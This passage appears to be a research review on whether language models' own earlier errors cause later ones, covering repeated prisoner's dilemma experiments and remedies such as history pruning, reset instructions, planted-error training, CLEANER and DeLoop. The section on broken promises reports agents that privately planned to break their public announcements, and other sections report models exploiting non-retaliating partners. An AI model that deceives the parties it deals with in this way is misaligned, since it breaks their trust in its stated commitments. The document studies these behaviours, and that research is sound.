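In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, some of them against simple programs. The prompt gave the payoffs and all the moves so far, used the neutral labels F and J for the two options, and asked for a one-letter answer. One program defected in round 1 and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, or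 replaced points with dollars or coins.

This was a reaction to the partner's move, so it isn't evidence of self-conditioning. From round 3 onwards, though, GPT-4's record also contained its own defection, and its partner had gone back to cooperating. GPT-4 may have been playing something like grim trigger, repeating its own last move, or exploiting a partner that didn't retaliate. Exploitation has some support, because GPT-4 also defected in all ten rounds when it was told in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and constant defection earns the most points against such a partner.

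Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round 3. Its own defection from round 2 was still in its context, so one earlier defection did not force it to keep defecting. They did not test telling GPT-4 that it could sometimes make mistakes itself.

### Own moves against partner's moves

Han and colleagues compared the influence of the two players' moves in 10,000 games they collected in August and September 2026. Five commercial models each played ten rounds against a copy of themselves and were told the number of rounds in the prompt. The researchers mainly wanted to test whether multiplying every payoff by the same number changes how models play, which in theory it shouldn't, so they used ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic,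 and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. The models produced only about two tokens per decision, so they had no written reasoning to rely on.

Changing the scale affected every model, and Grok 4.20 most of all. It cooperated in 27% of rounds at the smallest payoffs and 91% at one of the larger scales. The results that bear on self-conditioning are the averages for reciprocity and persistence:

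| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

A persistence of 0.69 means that Grok was 69 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, averaged over the partner's two possible moves. Persistence was greater than reciprocity in all five models. The difference was barely distinguishable from zero in Claude Haiku 4.5 but very large in Qwen3, which was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected.

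We would expect this if a model's own defection made it defect again. But the experiment didn't vary the models' past moves independently of everything else, and Han and colleagues say their measures describe the play without identifying its cause.

### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

A player with a fixed disposition also repeats its own moves. Suppose half the players always defect and the rest always cooperate, regardless of the history. In the combined data, every move after the first matches the same player's previous move, so persistence is 1 even though no move influenced another.

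The persona instructions created differences of this kind. Qwen3 cooperated in 7.2% of rounds when told that it was cooperative and in 79.8% when told that it was selfish. (The likely reason for this reversal, according to Han and colleagues, is that the prompt describes two suspects under interrogation, so a "cooperative" player might cooperate with the police.) We can work out how much persistence these two rates would produce in a player that ignores the history. If m is the average cooperation rate and V is the variance of the rate between players, then

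persistence = V / (m × (1 − m))

For Qwen3, m is 0.435 and V is 0.363² = 0.132, so the calculated persistence is 0.132 / 0.246 = 0.54, compared with a measured 0.75. The persona instruction, a single line in the prompt, could therefore account for more than two thirds of Qwen3's apparent tendency to repeat itself. For the other four models, the published persona effects would produce a persistence below 0.2, so the instruction explains much less of their results.

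This objection has a limit, because a language model carries no hidden character from round to round. Two runs with the same payoffs, language and persona start from an identical prompt and can diverge only through the random choice of tokens and the moves that follow. Calculating persistence separately for each exact prompt would therefore remove the effect of fixed dispositions. Han and colleagues combined the personas in their calculation, but the published game records should allow someone to redo it for each prompt.

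Even then, two other explanations would remain. One is that the round number may affect whether a player defects, regardless of what happened earlier in the game. A player who always cooperates in the first five rounds and defects in the last five has a persistence of 0.8. Cooperation fell over the ten rounds in these games, and models that knew when the game would end had a reason to defect in later rounds.

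The other is a delayed reaction to the partner. The measure of reciprocity uses only the partner's last move. GPT-4 kept defecting against a program that had defected once, in round 1. The program's defection started GPT-4's run of defections, but this measure would count most of the run as persistence.

The records of whole games are no clearer. About 60% of Qwen3's and Grok's records contained either ten cooperative moves or ten defections, compared with 9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A model with a fixed disposition would produce such records, but so would one that made its first move almost at random and then copied itself.

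### Giving the model a past move

An experimenter can avoid these problems by choosing the model's past move. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, did this with a history of one round. Their prompt stated what the model and its partner had supposedly chosen in the previous round and how many points each had earned, then asked for the next move. They used neutral labels and the same payoffs as in the earlier tables (3, 0, 5 and 1), and asked each model 50 times in each situation. The percentages show how often the model cooperated next:

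| Previous round | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the model defected | 100% | 2% | 0% | 54% | 98% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Both defected | 100% | 42% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Persistence, from these figures | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.27 | −0.14 |

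The first two rows differ only in the model's own move and the resulting points. That difference moved Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o from always cooperating to almost never cooperating. It had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and hardly any on Llama.

Persistence is negative in three of the five models, so a defection in their own record made them more likely to cooperate, averaged over the partner's moves. Reciprocity is at least as large as persistence in all five, whereas Han and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different models and prompts, so comparing them can't show how much of the persistence in whole games came from confounding. But the results do rule out a general tendency for models to repeat their last move.

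The researchers also showed the models two earlier rounds. The situations in which the partner cooperated both times come closest to a slip by the model in an otherwise peaceful game:

| The model's last two moves, oldest first | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cooperated, defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 64% | 100% |
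| Defected, cooperated | 100% | 96% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Defected, defected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected again every time they had defected in the previous round. A defection two rounds back had almost no effect if the model had cooperated since. Cooperating once seems to be enough to end a run of defections, but these three models would not have done so by themselves in this test.

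After defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated in the next round if the prompt showed only the defection, but always defected again if the prompt also showed an earlier round of mutual cooperation. A model that inferred its policy from its record should have done the opposite, since the earlier round is evidence that it tends to cooperate.

GPT-5 and Llama fit that account better. Both usually cooperated after one defection of their own and rarely after two, although the partner's moves were the same. But after two defections, the partner also appears not to retaliate, because it cooperated right after the first. A player who wants points therefore has good reason to keep defecting. The points in the prompt may also encourage this, because win-stay lose-shift repeats a defection that has just earned 5.

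The repetition was easy to override, whatever caused it. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Think about fair outcomes" to the one-round prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o always cooperated after defecting. "Play like a pro" had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose cooperation rate after defecting fell from 100% to 10%.

The models also rarely defected when they played real games. Each pair of models, including copies of the same model, played ten rounds and could see the full history. They cooperated in every round when the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and no other model defected. The settings made the models' answers nearly deterministic, so 50 answers to one prompt are much weaker evidence than 50 independent games.

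### Lasting defection by other routes

Longer games with written reasoning show how a model can end up defecting permanently without copying its own earlier moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of program and could see the previous ten rounds. The researchers interrupted its reasoning after each sentence, asked what kind of partner it was facing and what it would play, and recorded the probability it gave each answer.

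The model did worst against tit-for-tat. Its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, while the probability it assigned to the correct description of its partner fell from 0.56 to 0.43. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misclassified tit-for-tat as a partner that always defects. The two are impossible to tell apart when the visible rounds contain only mutual defection.

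The model's own defections helped create this situation by provoking its partner. The partner, playing tit-for-tat, defected because the model had, and the model then took those defections as a reason to defect again. This is the retaliation route, made worse by the model's false belief about who defected first.

Reasoning didn't help the model against tit-for-tat. Its probability of cooperating fell from 71% before it wrote any reasoning to 35% afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong description of tit-for-tat, it had held the right one earlier in the same trace. In one example from round 10, the model was almost certain that it was facing tit-for-tat before it reread its own defection from round 3. Eight sentences later, it no longer believed this, and its probability of defecting was rising. The model clearly considers its own past moves when it reasons, but a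 single trace can't show that rereading the defection caused the change.

The model's average probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98 against a program that always cooperated. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds, defected in the eighth and never cooperated again. The traces suggest that the model had worked out that its partner would always cooperate, which makes defecting the best reply, although the moves alone look like one mistake leading to others. In these traces, the model usually formed a view of its partner before choosing a move.

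Short-sighted planning can also lead to lasting defection. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares two ways of prompting a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the first, the model predicts the partner's next move and chooses the best reply. Defecting is the best reply to either move in the prisoner's dilemma, so this method leads to permanent defection regardless of the earlier moves. In the second, the model infers the partner's whole strategy and compares plans for the rest of the game, which can sustain cooperation.

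In tournaments between programs, a model's moves can't affect it through its context. Pal and colleagues describe a study by Willis and colleagues in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python function. The function played the games, so the strategy stayed fixed and no model read the earlier moves. When the researchers added random mistakes to the moves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies fell into more mutual defection and earned fewer points. Mistakes can therefore lead to more defection because of the strategy a model has chosen, even without self-conditioning. A direct comparison would have the same model play the same opponents once through its program and once move by move, with equally frequent mistakes.

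### Broken promises over ten rounds

If seeing its own bad behaviour made a model behave worse, we would expect broken promises to become more common as a game goes on. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested this in six games with groups of five agents. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. Everyone saw all the announcements and moves before the next round. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups made up of copies of one model:

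| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, going to a bar that may be crowded | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in round 2, then 12–28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fishing from a shared lake | 95% | down to 41% |
| GPT-5.2, paying into a shared pool | 97–100% | down to 1% in round 9 |
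| GPT-5.2, volunteering to pay a cost for the group | 10% | 33–38% by round 5 |

The third row is hard to reconcile with strong self-conditioning. After round 1, every Claude agent had broken its promise and seen four others break theirs, yet almost all of them kept their promises in round 2. Something in the result of the first round evidently influenced them more than the broken promises did.

The rates in the first two rows were near their maximum from the start, so their staying high doesn't show that broken promises led to more broken promises. The agents in those rows had mostly planned to break their word before announcing anything, so most of these defections weren't mistakes.

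Only GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game became clearly less reliable. Its broken promises there also most resembled slips, because the private plans had predicted just 4.5% of them. Self-conditioning could explain the rise in broken promises, but Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to let others volunteer. All five agents' behaviour changed together, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

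### Incoherent play

Models have played in ways that seem to make no sense, but few of these cases look like the result of an earlier mistake. Pal and colleagues gradually raised the cost of cooperating from 0 to 10 points and measured how often models cooperated with a partner who had just defected. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 100% to 10% at a cost of 5, then rose to 94% at a cost of 10, where cooperation no longer benefits the pair. We would expect the rate to decline steadily as the cost rises. The prompt contained only one earlier round, so the model had no long record to copy.

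In 98.4% of cases in the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Everyone earned more than they would have if all five had ordered the expensive meal.

Other oddities depend on the wording or format of the prompt. All five models in the payoff-scaling study cooperated more when told that they were selfish, as long as no payoff was greater than 1. At larger payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the instruction as intended. The instruction was present from the first round, so a model's own earlier moves can't have reversed its effect.

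Pal and colleagues report an older experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 played 100 rounds against a program that always defected. After round 50, the model started cooperating unconditionally, which no reasonable strategy would do. It may have been copying cooperative moves from its own record, but its context was also very long by then, which could have caused the same behavior by degrading the model's performance.

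### The flipped-move test

To find out whether a model's own defection causes later ones, researchers would need to change that move and leave everything else alone. The test could work like this:

1. A model plays ten rounds against a program that follows a fixed script of moves.
2. The researchers take a game in which the model cooperated in round 10 and make three copies of the history.
3. The first copy stays as it is. In the second, round 10 shows a defection by the model, with the points corrected to match. The third shows the same defection and adds a note that a software fault changed the move.
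4. The model plays another ten rounds from each copy, many times over, while the program makes the same moves in every run.

If the defection had a lasting effect, the model would cooperate less in the second version than in the first, well beyond round 11. If the note about the fault restored cooperation, that would suggest the model had been treating the defection as its policy, not just repeating its last move.

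No published study appears to have tested whether a model's accidental defection changes how it plays the rest of a game. The tests with one-round and two-round prompts come closest, but they measure only the next move and never present the defection as an accident. The note that changed GPT-4's behaviour was about its partner's mistakes. The idea that self-conditioning leads to lasting defection is therefore an inference from evidence that planted mistakes make models less accurate and that some models repeat a defection.

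A fixed script can also make the program seem not to retaliate. If the record shows the model defecting in round 10 and the program cooperating in round 11, the model may defect more to exploit this. The researchers could prevent this by telling the model to play tit-for-tat. Under that rule only the partner's last move matters, so the model's own past moves should not affect its choices. Any extra wrong moves after the flip would then be errors caused by its record, much like a fall in turn accuracy in the running sum.

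The edit may be unrealistic, since a model that almost never defects might react strangely to a defection it would not have made. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises this problem for edits to models' reasoning. It distinguishes text the model could plausibly have written from text it would not have, and gets the first kind by having the model generate the passage again many times. The same approach would work for moves. Starting from one saved, unedited history, researchers could sample the model's next move until they had both cooperative moves and defections, then continue the game from each. Only random token choice separates the two groups, so any later difference between them must come from that move.

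## Ways to stop earlier errors from causing later ones

A developer who wants to keep one mistake from leading to others can change the history a model reads, the instructions it gets at each turn, or the way it is trained. Changing the history is the quickest option and works with any model, but it can remove information the model needs.

### Dropping old turns

Sinha and colleagues tested Gemma3 12B on the running sum with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. The model's performance improved significantly as they made the window smaller.

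This works because the model needs only the last total, the new word and the dictionary. But a window can't repair a wrong total, because the words needed to recalculate it are no longer in the context.

A smaller window also shortens the context, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding mistakes. If the window delayed a run's first mistake, the shorter context must be the reason, because there were no earlier mistakes to hide.

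Cutting older history lowers performance when later steps depend on it. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B completed 31.7% of CodeGym's tool-use tasks with its full history and 18.0% without the older part. The share of tasks with a loop rose from 29.0% to 65.3%.

In a repeated game, a window of recent rounds hides the partner's earlier moves. That doesn't affect a tit-for-tat player, who needs only the partner's last move. But a player who sees only the last five rounds can't tell a partner who defected once by mistake from one who defects every ten rounds. The reasoning model that mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector had a similar problem, because it could see only the last ten rounds.

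Deleting only the model's own moves would cause a different problem. Suppose the model defects by accident and a tit-for-tat partner punishes it in the next round. Without a record of its own defection, the model may see the punishment as an unprovoked attack and retaliate. The model also couldn't play contrite tit-for-tat, which depends on knowing who defected first. A possible compromise is to replace the old rounds with four numbers, showing how often the partner cooperated after each of the four possible combinations of moves in the previous round. This would keep much of the information about the partner's behaviour without showing the model a long run of its own defections, but it would hide any recent change in that behaviour.

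### Omitting the model's earlier replies

In a conversation, the software can delete all the assistant's earlier replies and keep the user's messages. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tests this on Lost in Conversation, a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals a question piece by piece. Models often guess what the user wants before they have all the pieces, then stick to the guess. The researchers kept each conversation fixed and had GPT-5-mini rewrite only the final reply:

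| Task | Full conversation | Earlier replies omitted | Conversation rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Code | 15.8% | 73.7% | 64.4% |
| Database queries | 4.0% | 32.0% | 38.7% |
| Function calls | 34.8% | 82.6% | 61.3% |

The gains look larger than they would in normal use because the researchers chose conversations that the model had mostly failed. On a full set of 107 database conversations with another model, omitting the replies raised accuracy from 56.1% to 69.2%.

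The benchmark also suits this remedy unusually well, because the user's messages together contain the whole question. In a simulated customer-service task, however, the agent had to diagnose phone problems with tools, and the results appeared only on the assistant's side of the record. With the full record, the three models in the main comparison scored between 68% and 79%. When the software omitted the assistant's side, all three scored 0% because they repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps. In real chats, omitting the assistant's side helped when users asked something new or commented on a reply, but hurt when they continued from it.

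In the paper's own method, shown in the last column of the table, a second model describes what the user has asked for, using only the user's messages, and then compares the assistant's work with this description. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and a list of what the assistant got right. On the customer-service task, this avoided the collapse to 0%, but all three models still scored 7 to 12 points lower than with the full record.

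The assistant's earlier mistakes can also mislead the second model. The researchers tested this in a version that added the second model's analysis to the conversation without deleting anything. When the second model could see the assistant's replies while describing the request, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in code. Both results were worse than using no second model, though each comes from a single run on a small set of problems. Telling the second model to rely only on what the user had said didn't fully restore accuracy.

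Summarising the conversation didn't solve the problem either. A faithful summary preserves the assistant's mistakes, and a model instructed to write one scored between 47.7% and 53.3% on the full database set, compared with 56.1% for the unedited conversation and 75.7% for a rebuilt one.

Ideally, the software would delete only the passages that do harm. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* looked for harmful passages by removing 111 passages from 30 conversations, one at a time, and having the model rewrite its final reply. Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But for 16 passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points, up or down, while chance alone would produce about nine such changes. The harm therefore seems to come from a minority of passages. The rebuilding method doesn't target those passages specifically, and it kept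 only 5 of the 66 passages the researchers could check.

### Telling the model to ignore the history

An instruction to disregard earlier text would be more convenient than deleting it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested such instructions on false claims by a user, which is a different problem from a model's own errors. In each dialogue, the user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with growing insistence, and then one of several remedies followed. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions, which gives 14 pairs of model and dataset. A pair counted as restored if the model's answers were almost the same as without the user's claims:

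| Remedy | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore the earlier claims | 2 |
| The user admits to having been wrong | 2 |
| A system message warns about the claims | 2 |
| The model gets an instruction to verify its answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the dialogue | 11 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces the dialogue | 12 |
| The software deletes the history | 14 |
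| The software truncates the history to remove the claims | 14 |

The perfect scores are expected, because deleting or truncating the history leaves nearly the same prompt as in the comparison without false claims. They confirm that the effect comes from the text in the context, but deleting the history also removes everything useful in the dialogue.

The low scores make instructions look less useful than they are. Qwen2.5-14B gave the user's wrong answer to one set of questions a probability of 7.6% without pressure, 93.3% under pressure and 11.3% after an ordinary reset instruction. The instruction removed about 96% of the effect, but this pair of model and question set still failed because the remaining 3.7 points exceeded the limit of 2.5. In other pairs the instruction did little. On the harder question set, it lowered Mistral-7B's probability only from 91.5% to 75.0%, compared with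 9.1% without pressure.

Deleting only some of the user's claims also left part of their effect in place. In five of the worst-affected pairs, the claims raised the probability of the wrong answer by 46 points on average after a reset. The increase fell to 28 points when Shnaidman removed only the stronger claims, and to almost nothing when no claims remained.

Adding trusted evidence without deleting anything raised average accuracy to 93%, compared with 37% after an ordinary reset. But Shnaidman built the evidence from the answer key, so this method, like Serval's exact reminders of the count, requires someone to know the right answer already.

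These dialogues also included the model's replies, which often agreed with the user. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the lasting effect came from the user's claims and how much from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier replies. It also can't show whether telling the model to ignore its own mistakes would work any better.

### Cleaning up a failed attempt

Instead of deleting a failed solution, a model can try to improve it before using it. *Contextual Drag* calls this context denoising and tests two versions. In the first, the model revises the failed draft. In the second, it works out a general strategy without seeing the draft, then uses the strategy to filter out everything except the correct and useful steps. The table averages the published results for six open models:

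| Condition | HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | CRUXEval-I (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 59.2% | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| Failed draft | 48.6% | 28.9% | 52.1% |
| Revised draft | 59.3% | 36.0% | 62.2% |
| Filtered draft | 57.5% | 54.4% | 60.9% |

Filtering recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy on two of the tasks, while revision does so on only one. A model still has to read the whole draft to revise it, so the draft's mistakes can influence the revision too. Filtering starts from a strategy the draft can't have affected.

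Both methods at least double the computation, and the extra passes take more as the number of drafts grows. A model that started again without the draft would usually do as well or better with less computation. Cleaning a failed draft is worthwhile only when it contains something the model couldn't easily find again. This may have been true for Nemotron-32B on the mathematics problems, where it scored 92.0% with filtered drafts and 80.4% from scratch.

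### Checking each turn and taking a vote

Developers can also leave the history intact and prompt the model to do extra checking at each turn. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total and recalculate it if necessary, the thinking models barely benefited, but Gemma3 with prompted reasoning became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks made Gemma3's replies much longer and filled its context sooner, so its accuracy later collapsed more sharply than it did without them.

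Recalculating the sum from the start takes t additions at turn t. A model that did this at every turn would need 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 additions over 100 turns, instead of 100, and it could get any of them wrong. Recalculating also requires every earlier word, so it can't be combined with a short sliding window.

Sinha and colleagues compared majority voting with having Gemma3 12B write out its working. For the vote, the model answered each turn repeatedly until it had used as many tokens as the written working would. Voting improved accuracy only slightly, and much less than writing out the working did.

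This makes sense if the errors aren't independent. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three answers are wrong is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, and the chance of a wrong majority keeps falling as the number of answers grows. But if all the samples share a history that makes one particular wrong answer 60% likely, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win the vote. Voting did help in *Contextual Drag*, where each attempt started from a clean context.

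### Reinforcement learning with planted errors

Training can change how a model responds to a bad history without removing any of it. Reinforcement learning was already one of the original remedies for exposure bias, but ordinary reinforcement learning did little to protect the small models in *Pigeonholing*. The researchers therefore added mistakes to the training conversations:

1. Take a multiple-choice question with a known answer.
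2. Put a wrong answer into the conversation before it, either as the assistant's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion.
3. Let the model answer the question.
4. Give a reward only if the final answer is right, so repeating the planted mistake earns nothing.
5. Compare the reward with the prediction of a second network. Make the tokens of the answer more likely if it did better than predicted and less likely if it did worse, with a limit on how much one update can change.
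6. Repeat with many questions.

The researchers trained one version of each model on science questions and another on questions about what people think and feel. They then tested both on related benchmarks. With mistakes in the assistant's earlier replies, accuracy was 43% higher on average than after the same training without planted errors. This is a relative gain. The averages below, for three wrong answers in the history, rise by 15.5 percentage points:

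| Model | Type of question | Ordinary training | Training with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | logical | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | social | 46.3% | 62.7% |
| Gemma2-2B | logical | 28.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemma2-2B | social | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | logical | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | social | 47.3% | 65.2% |

Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, did not improve on logical questions. The remedy is therefore less general than the average suggests, and all three models are small.

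A model could also earn the reward by learning to avoid whatever answer the history contains, since the planted answers are wrong. Gemma2-2B's results on GPQA are consistent with this. After the training, it answered 33.8% of questions correctly with three wrong answers in its history, close to the 33.3% expected from ruling out the planted option and guessing among the other three. It answered only 14.1% correctly on a first attempt with a clean history, though the comparison is rough because the two results come from separate tests. A model that learned to avoid earlier answers would do badly when its earlier answer was right.

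Planted-error training didn't reliably help when models made their own mistakes. Each model was tested by answering the same question three times in a row, with its previous answers visible and no feedback. On GPQA, accuracy after three attempts was 41.9% with planted-error training and 40.9% with ordinary training for Qwen2.5-3B, and 54.0% and 53.0% respectively for Qwen3-4B. GPQA has 198 questions, so each of these differences is two questions. Gemma2-2B gained 8 points on GPQA but only 1 point on a social benchmark.

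*Pigeonholing* explains this by the difference between planted errors and a model's own. Planted errors can mislead a model on a question it could otherwise answer, and the training restores that ability. A model's own mistakes are concentrated on questions it can't answer, so teaching it to resist its old answer doesn't give it a better one. In a running sum, the model makes most of its mistakes on steps it can do, so the same training might help more there.

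### Training a model to start again

*Contextual Drag* trained GPT-OSS-20B to fall back on a fresh solution when it rejects an earlier draft. The researchers used 40,000 problems with incorrect drafts and 40,000 with correct ones, because training only on incorrect drafts would not teach the model to keep a correct one. For each incorrect draft, they combined a reasoning trace in which the model had rightly rejected the draft with a solution the model had written without seeing the draft. For each correct draft, they combined a trace in which the model had accepted the draft with a short passage reusing its answer. They then trained the model to predict the combined text.

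| Problem set | No draft, before training | Failed draft, before training | Failed draft, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 40.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 21.2% | 27.8% |

The training recovered about two thirds of the loss on AIME 2024 but less than a quarter on the other sets. The AIME 2024 set contains only ten problems, so the other three probably give a better idea of the usual benefit.

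The method made the model worse at using correct drafts, even though half of the training examples showed it using them. This would be a serious drawback in long tasks where most of the earlier work is right. The method also assumes that the model can start over, which an agent can't do if it has already sent an email or spent money.

### Removing failed steps from the training record

*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) cleans the trajectories that a model learns from so that the model makes fewer mistakes and has fewer of them in its context. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a successful run earns a reward for all its steps, including failed tool calls, so the training can reinforce the failures too.

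When code written by the model produces an error, CLEANER shows the model the error message and lets it try up to three times to fix the code. If an attempt works, CLEANER rolls the history back and replaces the failed code with the working code. When the two versions are similar, it treats the mistake as a small slip and keeps the original reasoning. When they differ a lot, it also replaces the reasoning, which might no longer match the code. The model then learns from a history in which its first attempt appears to have worked.

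For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 59.4% to 64.6% and on GPQA from 56.9% to 59.8%, compared with the same training on uncleaned trajectories. It made no difference on one version of a coding benchmark. The trained model got these results without the repair system running. Keeping the system on during the test added 2.5 points on AIME 2025 and less than a point on the other benchmarks, and took 8.8% more time.

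Keeping CLEANER on gives the model a falsified record, which lowered agents' performance in the experiments on cleaned histories. It probably did no harm here because a failed calculation usually has no lasting effects, so the corrected record is still consistent with the state of the system. If code deleted a file before it crashed, the corrected record would no longer match the files that exist. CLEANER also reacts only to error messages, so it misses code that runs without an error but gives the wrong answer.

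Cleaning also removes examples that could teach a model to recover from mistakes, whereas DAgger adds such examples. Xu, Chen and Li left 30% of trajectories uncleaned when they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to preserve its ability to debug its own work. Their trained models solved more problems, but the researchers didn't plant errors in the models' histories, so it isn't clear whether cleaner training makes a model more or less likely to make further mistakes after the first one.

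### Training an agent on its own loops

DeLoop uses an agent's failures as training examples. For each loop, Chen and colleagues record the repeated call as the worse choice. The better choice is the first later action in the same run that is different and not a repeat. The method needs no human labels and works even if the agent fails the task.

They train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that compares two possible outputs for the same context. If y⁺ is the better action, y⁻ the repeated one, P the model's probability for an action and P₀ the original model's probability, training reduces

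−ln σ(β × [ln(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − ln(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.05. At the start of training, P equals P₀, so both logarithms are zero. The loss falls as the ratio of the better action's probability to the repeated action's probability rises above its value in the original model.

In runs that summarized the older history, training Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs reduced the share of CodeGym tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%. It also cut the number of tokens per task by almost half, which saves computation once the training is done. But the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, most of the loops seem to have been a symptom of being stuck, and removing them did little to help it solve the tasks. Keeping the full history, with no extra training, gave a success rate of 31.7%.

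Larger models benefited more, perhaps because they more often had a useful action available once they stopped repeating themselves. The success rate rose from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B.

Blocking repeated calls takes fewer resources than training, but it doesn't make the model less likely to attempt them. When the software refused to run a repeated call and returned the old result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. After DeLoop training, it tried to do so in 13.6% of tasks.

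DeLoop counts only exact repeats of a call as loops, which limits what it can teach. The WebShop agent that kept rewording its search and getting irrelevant results wasn't repeating any call exactly, so its behaviour would have given DeLoop nothing to learn from.
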